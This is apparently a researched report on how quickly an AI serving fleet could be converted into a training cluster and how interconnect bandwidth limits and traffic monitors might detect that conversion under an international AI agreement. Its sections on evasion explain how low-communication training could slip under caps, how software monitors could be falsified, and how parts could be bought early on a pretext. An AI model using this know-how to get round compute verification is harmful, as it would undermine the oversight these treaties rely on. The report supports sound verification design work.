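# Converting an AI Serving Fleet into a Training Cluster: How Long It Takes and Who Could Notice

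## How a serving fleet differs from a training cluster

An AI data center holds thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), together with the networks, power and cooling they need. To train a new model, the chips work through a huge body of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A training cluster is a set of AI chips with a network good enough for thousands of them to train one model together. A serving fleet is a set of AI chips that runs finished models to answer users' requests, which is called serving or inference.

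Serving fleets and training clusters often use the same chips but differ in the network between them. Some proposed AI agreements build on that difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the US and China, describes low-bandwidth cabling as a way to let chips serve models but not train them. Such an interconnect limit caps the data rate between pods, which are groups of chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to the rest. The cap is high enough for serving but too low for ordinary large-scale training. The limit does little good if the operator can restore the full network over a weekend unnoticed, so its value depends on how long the restoration takes and on who could notice it, whether by satellite, from a power meter or during a site visit.

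### What the chips send each other

Operators usually spread training over many chips with data parallelism. They place a copy of the model on each group of chips and give each group a different share of a batch of text. Each group uses its share to compute a gradient, which contains a small correction for every parameter in the model. The copies have to stay identical, so the groups average their gradients and every copy applies that average before the next step begins. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

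Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate how much data has to move when training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient is about 810 GB. Each copy of the model has to both send and receive that much at every step, and a step lasted about six seconds.

A user's request is tiny by comparison. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs only 17 bits to identify each one. A thousand-token question therefore takes up about 2 KB. One user's question also has no bearing on another's, so two copies of a model that serve different users have nothing to average and little reason to communicate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes what passes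 between models during serving as "thin and sparse". Scher and Thiergart estimate that, for a pod of 128 chips, the gradient traffic of training is roughly 1.5 million times the token traffic of serving, before either is compressed, and they derive a tentative bandwidth limit from that gap.

A serving fleet still needs fast links. Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter needs about 810 GB of memory, and a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has 640 GB, so one copy has to span more than one server. The chips that share a copy must exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow links between them would ruin serving as well as training. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of perhaps 128 chips serve large models most efficiently. Traffic within a copy is therefore heavy in both kinds of work, but only training has heavy traffic between copies, which is what an interconnect limit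 is meant to restrict.

### The three networks

A data center built for training has three separate networks. The H100 servers that Microsoft rents out through Azure have all three.

The scale-up network connects the chips within one server or rack at very high speed. In the Azure machines it is Nvidia's NVLink, which joins the eight GPUs of a server at 900 GB/s.

The scale-out network, or back-end network, connects servers or racks to one another for training. Each Azure server has eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand ports, for a total of 400 GB/s. InfiniBand is a type of network that came out of supercomputing. Its network cards move data directly from GPU memory in one server to GPU memory in another, without involving either server's main processor. In a large cluster, the scale-out network runs through layers of switches. Its longer links are glass fiber, with a plug-in optical transceiver at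 each end that converts electrical signals to light and back.

The front-end network is the ordinary one, carrying users' requests, stored data and management traffic. On the Azure servers, it runs through a single 80 Gb/s (10 GB/s) card.

A serving fleet needs a front-end network to reach its users, and its scale-up network comes built into the server or rack, but it may lack a scale-out network. *Inference Requirements*, a design guide from the network equipment maker Juniper, says that training fills back-end networks with GPU-to-GPU traffic, while serving consists mostly of requests and answers that cross the front end. The guide says this is "commonly" the case, but there are exceptions. An operator may want a scale-out network for serving too, to spread one very large model over several servers, or may have bought servers that come with scale-out ports, as Azure's do. A fleet that only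 serves models may therefore still be able to train one.

### What a missing scale-out network costs

An engineer tested this on Azure and published the results on a personal blog as *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning*. The engineer trained three openly available models on one to eight servers, or 8 to 64 H100 GPUs, first over InfiniBand and then over the front-end card with TCP, the internet's general-purpose protocol. Each comparison kept the model, batch size and training code the same. The speeds below are in tokens per second.

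| Model | One server | Eight servers, InfiniBand | Eight servers, front-end network | Advantage of InfiniBand, two to eight servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65,000 | 503,000 | 18,700 | 26 to 28 times |
| Qwen2.5-72B | does not fit | 30,200 | 784 | 38 to 45 times |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11,600 | 83,600 | 1,500 | 56 to 57 times |

On a single server, the choice of network made no difference because no data left the machine. Eight servers training the 7B model over the front-end network had less than a third of the throughput of one server. One training step took 0.50 seconds on a single server, 0.52 seconds on eight servers with InfiniBand and 14 seconds on eight servers over the front-end network.

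The slowdown comes from GPUs waiting for data. The training method in the test splits the model's parameters among all the GPUs, so the servers have to exchange data three times for each of the 7B model's 28 layers, or 84 times a step. The engineer estimates that each exchange moves about 250 MB between servers, which takes 0.6 milliseconds over InfiniBand and 78 milliseconds over the front end. Over the front end, the exchanges add up to 6.5 seconds a step, about half of the measured delay. Mixtral slowed down the most because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token. The servers still have to exchange all 47 billion, so the GPUs have less computing to do while the data moves.

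These ratios fairly measure the loss to an operator who changes only the network, but a determined operator would do better. The TCP connection reached only 3.2 GB/s on a card rated at 10 GB/s, so tuning alone might narrow the gap by up to a factor of three. The engineer did not test the fast kinds of Ethernet that manufacturers build for training, so the results are not evidence against them. The batches were small, and larger ones would give the GPUs more to do between exchanges. The operator could also pick a training method that communicates less. Scher and Thiergart think that averaging less often and compressing the gradients could together cut the traffic of ordinary data-parallel training about 10,000-fold. The test was also a fine-tuning job on at most 64 GPUs, which is far smaller than a run on tens of thousands.

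In the test, the engineer moved the job from one network to the other by changing a single software setting. A different setting, meant to disable InfiniBand, had no effect, and traffic kept crossing InfiniBand at full speed. An operator who already has a scale-out network can therefore start using it by restarting a job, and a configuration file is poor evidence that the network is idle.

### The fixed set

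The idea of governing AI through this gap goes back to export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of advanced chips, asked the public for technical ways to keep buyers from combining restricted chips in large numbers to train large models. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely among themselves but could not communicate with anything outside at more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Chips restricted in this way might be exempt from the controls. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, responded to the request by introducing the "fixed set", a small group of tightly networked chips that their owner cannot easily network with others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms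 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work. Each chip is authorized in advance to connect only with the other chips in its pod, a tamper-resistant circuit verifies the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect a change. There is still no settled way to replace a broken chip in such a pod, or to prevent a few compromised devices from carrying averaged gradients between pods.

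A fixed set needs chips with the mechanism built in. Scher and Thiergart proposed a version for the chips that data centers already have, which puts the limit in the networking equipment and has inspectors and security cameras check it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has since begun to test bandwidth limits on real AI chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Scher and Thiergart say governments could loosen the limit simply by switching equipment. They count this as an advantage but also as a weakness, because a government that had changed its mind about the treaty could do the same. To convert a fleet, an owner of fixed sets would have to defeat the chips' security, while an owner under the retrofitted limit would mostly need parts and labor, and one can try to estimate how long those take.

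### The steps of a conversion

Conversion covers all the work that turns a serving fleet into a training cluster. A fleet with no scale-out network has to go through six steps:

1. Obtain the parts: switches, network cards, optical transceivers and fiber.
2. Install the switches, with rack space, power and cooling for them.
3. Run the links from every server to its switches and from switch to switch.
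4. Set the topology, the pattern in which chips, switches and cables connect. Each cable has to end in the right port, and the switches need matching instructions for routing traffic.
5. Change the software. Training programs replace serving programs, and the training data and storage for saved copies of the model have to be within reach.
6. Test the whole, and repair or remove whatever fails.

Chips that have served users for months still need testing before they are used for training. In a serving fleet, a faulty server affects only the requests it handles. In training, every copy of the model waits for the copies' updates to be averaged, so one bad link can hold up thousands of healthy chips. The operator therefore has to fix faults that it could ignore when the fleet was serving users.

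Conversion time runs from the start of this work to the first productive step of a large training run. Test runs do not count. Conversion usually takes less time than the sum of its tasks because they can overlap. For example, one crew can lay fiber in one hall while another tests the next. Buying the switches is the slowest task, and an operator who does it a year early, on an innocent pretext, may do it when nobody is watching for it.

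Breakout time here means conversion time plus the length of the training run that follows. Arms control experts use the term for the time a state would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses it for the time from starting to build a superintelligence to succeeding. If the forbidden training run would take 90 days, a one-day conversion gives a breakout time of 91 days, and inspectors would have to recognise the training itself. A 90-day conversion would give them 180 days, and during the first 90 they could look for deliveries, crews and new cables.

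### Where a conversion can start

How many of the six steps remain depends on the state of the network when the operator begins.

| Starting state | Work that remains | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-out network present and in use | Software, a brief test | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that moves machines between serving and training every night |
| Present but throttled | Lifting the limit, software, testing | Racks held below a bandwidth limit |
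| Miswired or unplugged | Links, topology, software, testing | Imbue, an AI company that had to rewire a cluster of 4,088 GPUs |
| Never installed | All six steps | Colossus, the 100,000-GPU cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI |
| Chips unsuited to training | New chips, or a training method that the old ones can run | Nvidia's racks of Groq chips, a design for serving |

Google's TPU pods do not fit neatly into any row, because their scale-up network alone can join thousands of chips.

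A search of the web and research preprints found no published account of how long it takes to convert a large serving fleet, so this section uses these cases as imperfect substitutes. Imbue and xAI were building training clusters from the start, with no users to keep online and no reason to hide the work, and they spent part of their time getting new servers to work. An operator with a serving fleet already has working servers but may have to keep the service online during the conversion, perhaps while keeping the work secret. DeepSeek's machines, by contrast, already have the network that an interconnect limit would remove.

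## DeepSeek's nightly switch between serving and training

The quickest conversion needs no new hardware, and DeepSeek converts some of its servers this way every night. In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, a page on GitHub from early 2025, DeepSeek reported that it serves its models from all of its servers at the daytime peak and moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand is low. Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, the service used up to 278 servers and an average of 226.75. Each server has eight H800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower NVLink to satisfy export rules.

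The peak of 2,224 GPUs is slightly more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* by its engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025). The peak exceeds the average by about 51 servers, or 9,800 GPU-hours a day. DeepSeek did not say how long a switch takes or what the servers did at night. They may have run many small experiments rather than one large training run. DeepSeek's account shows that servers can switch from serving to training and back within a day, but the best evidence for how long each step takes comes from other measurements.

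### Why DeepSeek serves over a training network

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each layer has separate blocks of parameters called experts, and a token goes to one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. A GPU works efficiently only when it applies the same parameters to many tokens at once, but a typical expert receives one token in 32. DeepSeek therefore pools requests from many users and spreads the experts over many servers. Each GPU then holds only a few experts and receives many tokens for each, but the servers have to send tokens to their experts and back at every layer.

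Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the network limits this method's speed. If each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, the round trip moves about 6 MB per GPU, which takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, so each layer takes twice as long, and the model's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to 67 tokens a second, though in practice DeepSeek delivered 20 to 22. At 1 GB/s, the limit would be 1.4 tokens a second, too slow for a commercial service.

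Reading a prompt and writing an answer also put different loads on a GPU. The model can read many tokens of a prompt at once, which takes a lot of computing. It writes an answer one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching data from memory. DeepSeek gives each task its own pool, with groups of 4 servers for reading (prefill) and groups of 18 for writing (decode). The reading servers have to send the writing servers the KV cache, the intermediate results stored for every token so far. In DeepSeek-V3, the cache is about 70 KB per token. A conversation of 5,000 tokens, roughly DeepSeek's average, therefore has a 350 MB cache, compared with about 10 KB for the text itself. An interconnect limit that allowed only for the text would severely slow a service whose two pools were in different pods.

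Even so, DeepSeek's way of serving does not need a fast network across the whole fleet. The company's daily totals and its throughput per server imply that about 96 servers were reading and 131 were writing on average. One writing group of 18 servers thus needs about three reading groups of 4, or 30 servers with 240 GPUs in all. Those GPUs would fit in the 256-chip pod of BIS's example, but DeepSeek would also have to keep its stored KV caches inside the pod, because it reuses them for over half of its input. An interconnect limit could therefore leave such a service largely intact.

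The groups could also be smaller or larger. A few months earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the smallest writing group at 40 servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source system that nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput per server with a total of 12 servers (96 GPUs).

### How common such serving is

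By 2026 the method had spread well beyond DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that split reading from writing and spread experts widely, along with hosting companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks. These services depend heavily on fast links. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated the serving of four mixture-of-experts models on a range of networks, some of them poor. Communication made up 89% of the total for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a larger share for the other three.

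Newer hardware can take much of this traffic off the scale-out network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has a scale-up network that joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that such a rack would raise the ceiling from 67 tokens a second to about 1,200. An operator who keeps each copy of a model within one rack has less need for a fast network between racks.

Many companies also keep training and serving apart. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, describes separate clusters that may be in different data centers, connected by 10 to 200 Gb/s Ethernet. A company with that arrangement could not easily add its serving fleet to a run on its training cluster, and would have to convert the fleet into a separate training cluster. Fast links within groups of serving chips are common at the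 leading companies, but it is unclear how many fleets have a network that joins all the groups, as DeepSeek's does.

### From the last request to the first training step

The operator first stops sending new requests to the chosen servers and lets them finish the ones they have. At DeepSeek's speed, a 10,000-token answer takes about eight minutes. An operator in a hurry can cut long answers off or restart them elsewhere. The operator then shuts down the serving program, which frees the GPUs' memory, and starts the training program.

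ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has measured how long a training program takes to start. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports times for two large jobs, one for a language model on 11,520 GPUs and one for a model that also handles images. Both resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

| Stage | Language model, 1,440 servers | Multimodal model, 384 servers |
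|---|---|---|
| Launch the program on every server | 21 s | 10 s |
| Set up the model and connect the GPUs | 41 s | 22 s |
| Load the checkpoint | 3 min 13 s | 10 min 12 s |
| Prepare the supply of training data | 18.5 s | 5 min 17 s |
| Total | about 4.5 min | about 16 min |

The servers also have to download the job's software, which usually takes 20 to 40 seconds, and install and check further packages, which takes another 100 to 300 seconds. Over one week on a ByteDance cluster, jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took six or seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and some took 15 or more.

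These times are for successful starts. In one case, 252 servers requested the same package at once, the system that supplied it throttled the downloads, and the job crashed before training began. Another job, on 4,864 GPUs, had 26 full starts in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. An operator attempting its first run on a newly converted fleet should expect similar failures and repeated starts.

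The text for a training run takes up little space. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 31 TB at 17 bits each. DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), about an older cluster of A100 GPUs, describes storage servers with sixteen 15.36 TB drives, so one server could hold all of that text several times over. A real run would use more servers for speed, and images or video would take up far more space, but an operator training a text model would not have to buy a conspicuous amount of storage.

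DeepSeek has little to reconnect at this point. Each of its H800 servers has a separate 400 Gb/s card for the storage network. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), a list of software the company has released, one file system holds training data, checkpoints and the service's KV caches. The same communication library moves tokens between experts in training and serving.

A job that gives up its servers every morning must be able to stop without losing its work. On the A100 cluster, DeepSeek's scheduler signals a job to stop, and the job saves a checkpoint and later resumes from it. Saving and loading take a few seconds each. Jobs also save every five minutes in case of a sudden failure. DeepSeek may handle the nightly switch differently on its newer servers, but it had the necessary tools by 2024.

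Finally, the operator has to know that the network works. ByteDance's 11,520 GPUs set up communication with one another in less than seven seconds, but GPUs can connect successfully and still communicate slowly. DeepSeek checked link speeds, GPU memory and computation on the A100 cluster every week and removed servers that failed, so most jobs could start without a special test. Serving with widely spread experts also exercises the InfiniBand links all day, but most of that traffic stays within groups of servers, so some faults between groups might appear only once training begins.

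### Memory for serving and for training

Loading the checkpoint takes so long because a model in training is several times larger than the same model in service. Serving takes 2 bytes per parameter in the common 16-bit format. Training usually uses an optimizer called Adam, which adjusts each parameter using running averages of its gradient and of the gradient's square. This usually takes 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 4 for each average, or 16 bytes in all. A ByteDance checkpoint for a model with 25 billion parameters takes up 400 GB, which is also 16 bytes per parameter.

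DeepSeek saves memory in both serving and training. It does most of its serving arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which can reduce the parameters to about 1 byte each. In training, it stores the exact copy and the gradient at 4 bytes each and the two averages at 2 bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter, not counting any working copy. The table applies these figures to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters and to servers with 640 GB of GPU memory.

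| Use | Bytes per parameter | Memory | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, 8-bit | 1 | 0.67 TB | 2 |
| Serving, 16-bit | 2 | 1.34 TB | 3 |
| Training, DeepSeek's recipe | at least 12 | 8.1 TB | 13 |
| Training, usual recipe | 16 | 10.7 TB | 17 |

These are minimums, since serving also needs memory for KV caches and training needs it for intermediate results. DeepSeek's 278 servers have 178 TB of GPU memory, which is enough for training on the whole fleet, but a small fleet or pod may not have enough. For example, sixteen servers could hold five copies of DeepSeek-V3 for serving in 16-bit, but not one copy for training by the usual recipe, unless the operator moved part of it to the servers' slower main memory.

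A new training run starts from random parameters, so it has no checkpoint to load and can start faster than ByteDance's. Based on the sum of the steps, an operator with working training software and an intact network could probably convert a fleet like DeepSeek's in under an hour if nothing failed. A day is a more cautious estimate for the first attempt at full size.

Either figure is small compared with the training run that follows, so breakout time for an operator in DeepSeek's position is practically the length of that run. Zhao and colleagues put the compute for training DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ for all 14.8 trillion tokens. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the 2,224 GPUs of the daytime peak would finish in about 48 days. With only the GPU-hours that the service leaves free each day, training would take almost nine months.

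### Operators without training software

A company that has only hosted finished models would need longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes what its developers needed besides the training program: systems to deliver data, place work on servers and recover from failures, and procedures to test changes and launch large jobs. There seems to be no published measurement of how long a team takes to set this up from nothing. Some of the parts are free, including DeepSeek's file system and communication library, but the company would still have to make them work together on its own fleet. Weeks to a few months is a reasonable guess for a competent team.

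Inspectors could not count on that delay, because the team can write and debug most of the software on a few rented servers long before the conversion starts, without changing anything in the serving fleet. The delay also does not apply to companies that already train their own models, including the operators of some of the largest serving fleets.

### Lending serving machines to training

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of switch because it saves money. *Aryl* (2022) describes a scheduler that lends idle serving machines to training jobs and takes them back when users return. In tests on 64 GPUs and simulations based on 15 days of records from more than 50,000 company jobs, it cut the average wait in the queue by a factor of 1.53 and the average time to finish a job by a factor of 1.50, compared with a scheduler that did not lend machines or resize jobs. It also raised cluster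 use by up to 26.9%.

Newer systems mostly lend GPUs to reinforcement learning, for the step in which a model attempts many tasks. A program then scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving, and it takes up most of the training time. The share was over 70% in tests by Gao and colleagues, and *RLBoost* (2025) gives a figure of up to 90%. RLBoost moves this work to spare GPUs that their owner can reclaim at any moment.

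Gao and colleagues run these attempts on the same GPUs that are answering users. When they replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s, the GPUs used only 19% of their computing capacity on average. Their system, ROSE, keeps both models in memory and gives users priority. In experiments with 16 to 48 training GPUs and 16 to 64 serving GPUs, its training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and the service still met its response-time targets. *ModelLess* (2026) instead hands over whole GPUs, because a second large model would take up memory that the service needs for KV caches. The service then needs some seconds to resume.

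This division of labor matters for an interconnect limit because it requires so little data transfer. After each training step, the serving GPUs need only the changes to the model's parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, where these changes compress to a few gigabytes. The clusters that generate attempts download them from ordinary cloud storage and have no direct connection to the training cluster. Even at 1 GB/s, such a download would take seconds. A serving fleet under an interconnect limit could therefore do most of the computing for reinforcement learning without any conversion, as long as the operator had a smaller training cluster elsewhere to update the parameters.

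### Colossus as a serving fleet

In 2026 a much larger cluster built for training switched to serving. xAI built Colossus 1 near Memphis in 2024, and SpaceX obtained it by acquiring xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). On 6 May 2026, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to the cluster, which by then had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* confirms that the agreement covers all of the site's computing capacity, which the company would use to improve service for Claude subscribers. xAI would continue on a separate cluster, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

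Colossus 1 has presumably kept the scale-out network that xAI installed for training, because neither company announced a change to it and removing it would cost money and gain them nothing. Anthropic also trains models on Nvidia GPUs, so it has the software to do so. If the lease allows training, the fleet is in much the same position as DeepSeek's, with about a hundred times as many GPUs.

A run across all of Colossus 1 would still be harder to start than one on DeepSeek's servers. The cluster mixes H100, H200 and GB200 chips, which work at different speeds, so an operator might use only one type. Delays also grow with the size of the job. In ByteDance's jobs on more than 1,000 GPUs, the slowest server typically took about 1.5 times as long as the median to install its software, and in extreme cases four times or more. Those measurements only cover jobs on up to 11,520 GPUs. A first run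 on 100,000 or more could take days to start, but Anthropic would not need to bring in equipment or lay cable.

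## Racks held below a bandwidth limit

An interconnect limit would let the operator of a cluster like Colossus 1 keep serving users but would slow the links between pods to a tiny fraction of their normal speed. In an example Scher and Thiergart worked out in 2024, networking equipment connects each pod of about 128 chips to everything else, and a physical switch on the equipment sets the speed to either about 1 Mb/s or perhaps 400 Gb/s. Inspectors can check the switch's position, in person or by camera, without seeing the model, the code or the users' data.

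At the slow setting, a pod can send and receive 125 KB/s, at most a thousandth of what a standard Ethernet cable carries. Scher and Thiergart estimated how much data a pod exchanges with the outside during training and during serving, and chose a speed between the two.

### Working out the limit

Both estimates are for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta did most of its training with 128 H100s per copy of the model, which is where the pod size comes from. A pod sends and receives one gradient per step, at 2 bytes per parameter and 6.2 seconds per step, so the traffic in each direction is:

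405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

For serving, the estimate starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs read about 5,000 tokens of prompts a second. At the same rate per chip, 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens a second, and each token takes 17 bits:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB/s

Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens a second on 16 GPUs, or 17 KB/s for a pod. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure to be safe. As a check, they also calculate how much text a pod must receive during training. Each pod gets 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 45 KB/s, which is the same order of magnitude.

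Dividing 131 GB/s by 85 KB/s gives the ratio of 1.5 million. The weakest step is the scaling from 16 GPUs to 128, because chips in larger pods may each process more tokens. If the serving estimate were ten times too low, the ratio would still be about 150,000, but serving would exceed the cap, which is only about 1.5 times the estimate.

### Training that communicates less

The gap is much smaller for training methods that need less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods average their changes. In an experiment with a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training while averaging only once every 500 steps. With 1.1 billion parameters, it did slightly worse when it averaged every 125 steps, and worse still when it averaged every 500. Another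 method, CocktailSGD, compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without hurting the result.

Scher and Thiergart round each saving to a factor of 100 and assume the two multiply. A pod would then exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, which is still about 150 times what serving needs and about 100 times the cap of 125 KB/s. Under the cap, the pods would compute for ten minutes and then wait 18 hours for the averaging to finish, so a run that would otherwise take 90 days would take about 25 years.

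Scher and Thiergart describe the figure of 13.1 MB/s as rough. It combines results from models hundreds of times smaller than Llama with a compression result from fine-tuning, which may not carry over to training from scratch. Future methods could also do better. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these methods will entirely close the gap between training and serving, but expect the cap may have to change over time.

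They also checked pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. A model designed for this could process 12.5 tokens a second through the capped link, or 1,250 if compression cut the traffic 100-fold. Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million tokens a second, about 2,000 times the rate with compression.

MIRI's draft agreement had a related weakness. It requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it counts chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 Gb/s. That threshold is about 3.1 GB/s, some 240 times the 13.1 MB/s above. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of training spread over many small groups of chips and concludes that the threshold left a loophole. MIRI has since required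 owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory as well. The change nearly doubles the estimated cost of a secret frontier-scale run, which would also need five times as many groups. The rule is meant for unregistered chips, not pods in a declared serving fleet, but the loophole shows that a bandwidth threshold based on ordinary training can be far too high.

### Why the link has to open sometimes

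The cap would also make the fleet nearly useless if it applied all the time. Before a pod can serve Llama 3.1 405B, it has to load 810 GB of parameters, which takes 75 days at 125 KB/s. An uncompressed gradient is the same size as the model, so any cap low enough to prevent pods from exchanging uncompressed gradients would also prevent them from loading the model.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest turning on the fast setting from time to time, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, the model loads in 16 seconds, so the link needs to be fast only briefly. They leave the details to later work. One option is to put the new model on a server that the inspectors trust, check it there, and only then send it to the pod. Loading also moves data in only one direction, unlike averaging gradients.

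The fast setting could be much slower than 400 Gb/s. At 1 GB/s the model would load in about 14 minutes, which is tolerable for a load that happens every two days. If the operator then left the link at that speed, each step of ordinary training would take about 14 minutes instead of six seconds.

A cap that allows only for text also restricts how the operator can serve users. At 125 KB/s, moving one of DeepSeek's 350 MB KV caches from a reading server to a writing server would take 47 minutes, so both servers must be in the same pod. DeepSeek's groups of about 240 GPUs would not fit in a 128-GPU pod, but LMSYS's 96-GPU system would.

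### The 2026 prototypes

In July 2026 MIRI published the results of a small test of this idea on real chips. Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin ran the test under Scher's supervision. They rented two servers from Azure, each with two A100 GPUs, and connected them with a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Every 15 seconds, a program on each server recorded how much data had crossed the link.

They then ran several kinds of work and compared the traffic between the servers:

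| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B or a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Bursts of up to 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

Short videos caused less traffic than images because each video takes so long to compute. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 MB/s, with a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. All the serving work stayed below 1 MB/s except when a server first loaded its model.

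The DiLoCo run averaged its two copies only once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each burst was still more than a hundred times the threshold, and the monitor flagged it.

The monitor raised an alarm but did not slow the training. Under a hard cap of 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take almost four months to cross the link, while the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about a day. For a model this small, the alarm is therefore a better safeguard against low-communication training than a cap would be.

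Serving text uses so much less bandwidth than training that the two would remain distinguishable even if these figures contained large errors. Images leave less margin. The test produced one image every two seconds, but a pod of 128 chips would produce many more and soon exceed 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart foresaw this problem and suggested restricting most pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

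Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many other limitations of their test. Four GPUs don't represent a production cluster well, and the models were small enough to run on one or two of them. The servers did not use the KV caching that commercial services depend on. The monitor covered only the main network card and the links inside each server. It was also ordinary software running on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider this acceptable for a company voluntarily building confidence within one country, but not for an agreement between rivals.

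Hardware would make the readings harder to falsify. According to MIRI, the hardware engineering firm Amodo has prototyped a limiter for single trays, the units that slide into a rack. The limiter uses data processing units (DPUs), programmable network processors with their own memory that can handle traffic without the server's main processor. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a different experiment with a DPU, Nvidia's BlueField-3, which supports 400 Gb/s links. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's main pilot, which records traffic on a rack of H200 GPUs, recomputes some of the work, and does not depend on a bandwidth limit.

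Attacks on such devices by hired experts would be more informative than further tests by their designers. The startup Lucid Computing is running an 18-month programme of this kind on racks of H100 servers, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its failures and its successes. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists detection of network traffic above approved thresholds among the targets.

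### Higher caps for newer racks

The bandwidth cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 is already too low for current hardware, because serving traffic grows as chips get faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU can now process up to about 10,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s for a 72-GPU rack, or 11 times the cap.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much higher cap of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s. The design treats each rack of 72 GB200 GPUs as a pod and assumes that it serves a model with 6 trillion parameters, a guess at the size of Anthropic's Fable. Such a rack could read about 450,000 tokens a second, which is 1.8 MB/s of plain text, or up to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Requests with many images could raise the traffic to 60 MB/s, about half the cap.

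| Source | Pod | Traffic when serving text | Cap in each direction | Time to load the served model at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 125 KB/s | 75 days |
| MIRI, July 2026 | 2 A100s | 10 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 39 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | up to 6 MB/s | 125 MB/s | 13 hours |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. It lets the operator load a model overnight without a fast setting. But it is almost ten times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart allow for low-communication training of a 405-billion-parameter model, so the cap alone would do little to hinder such a run.

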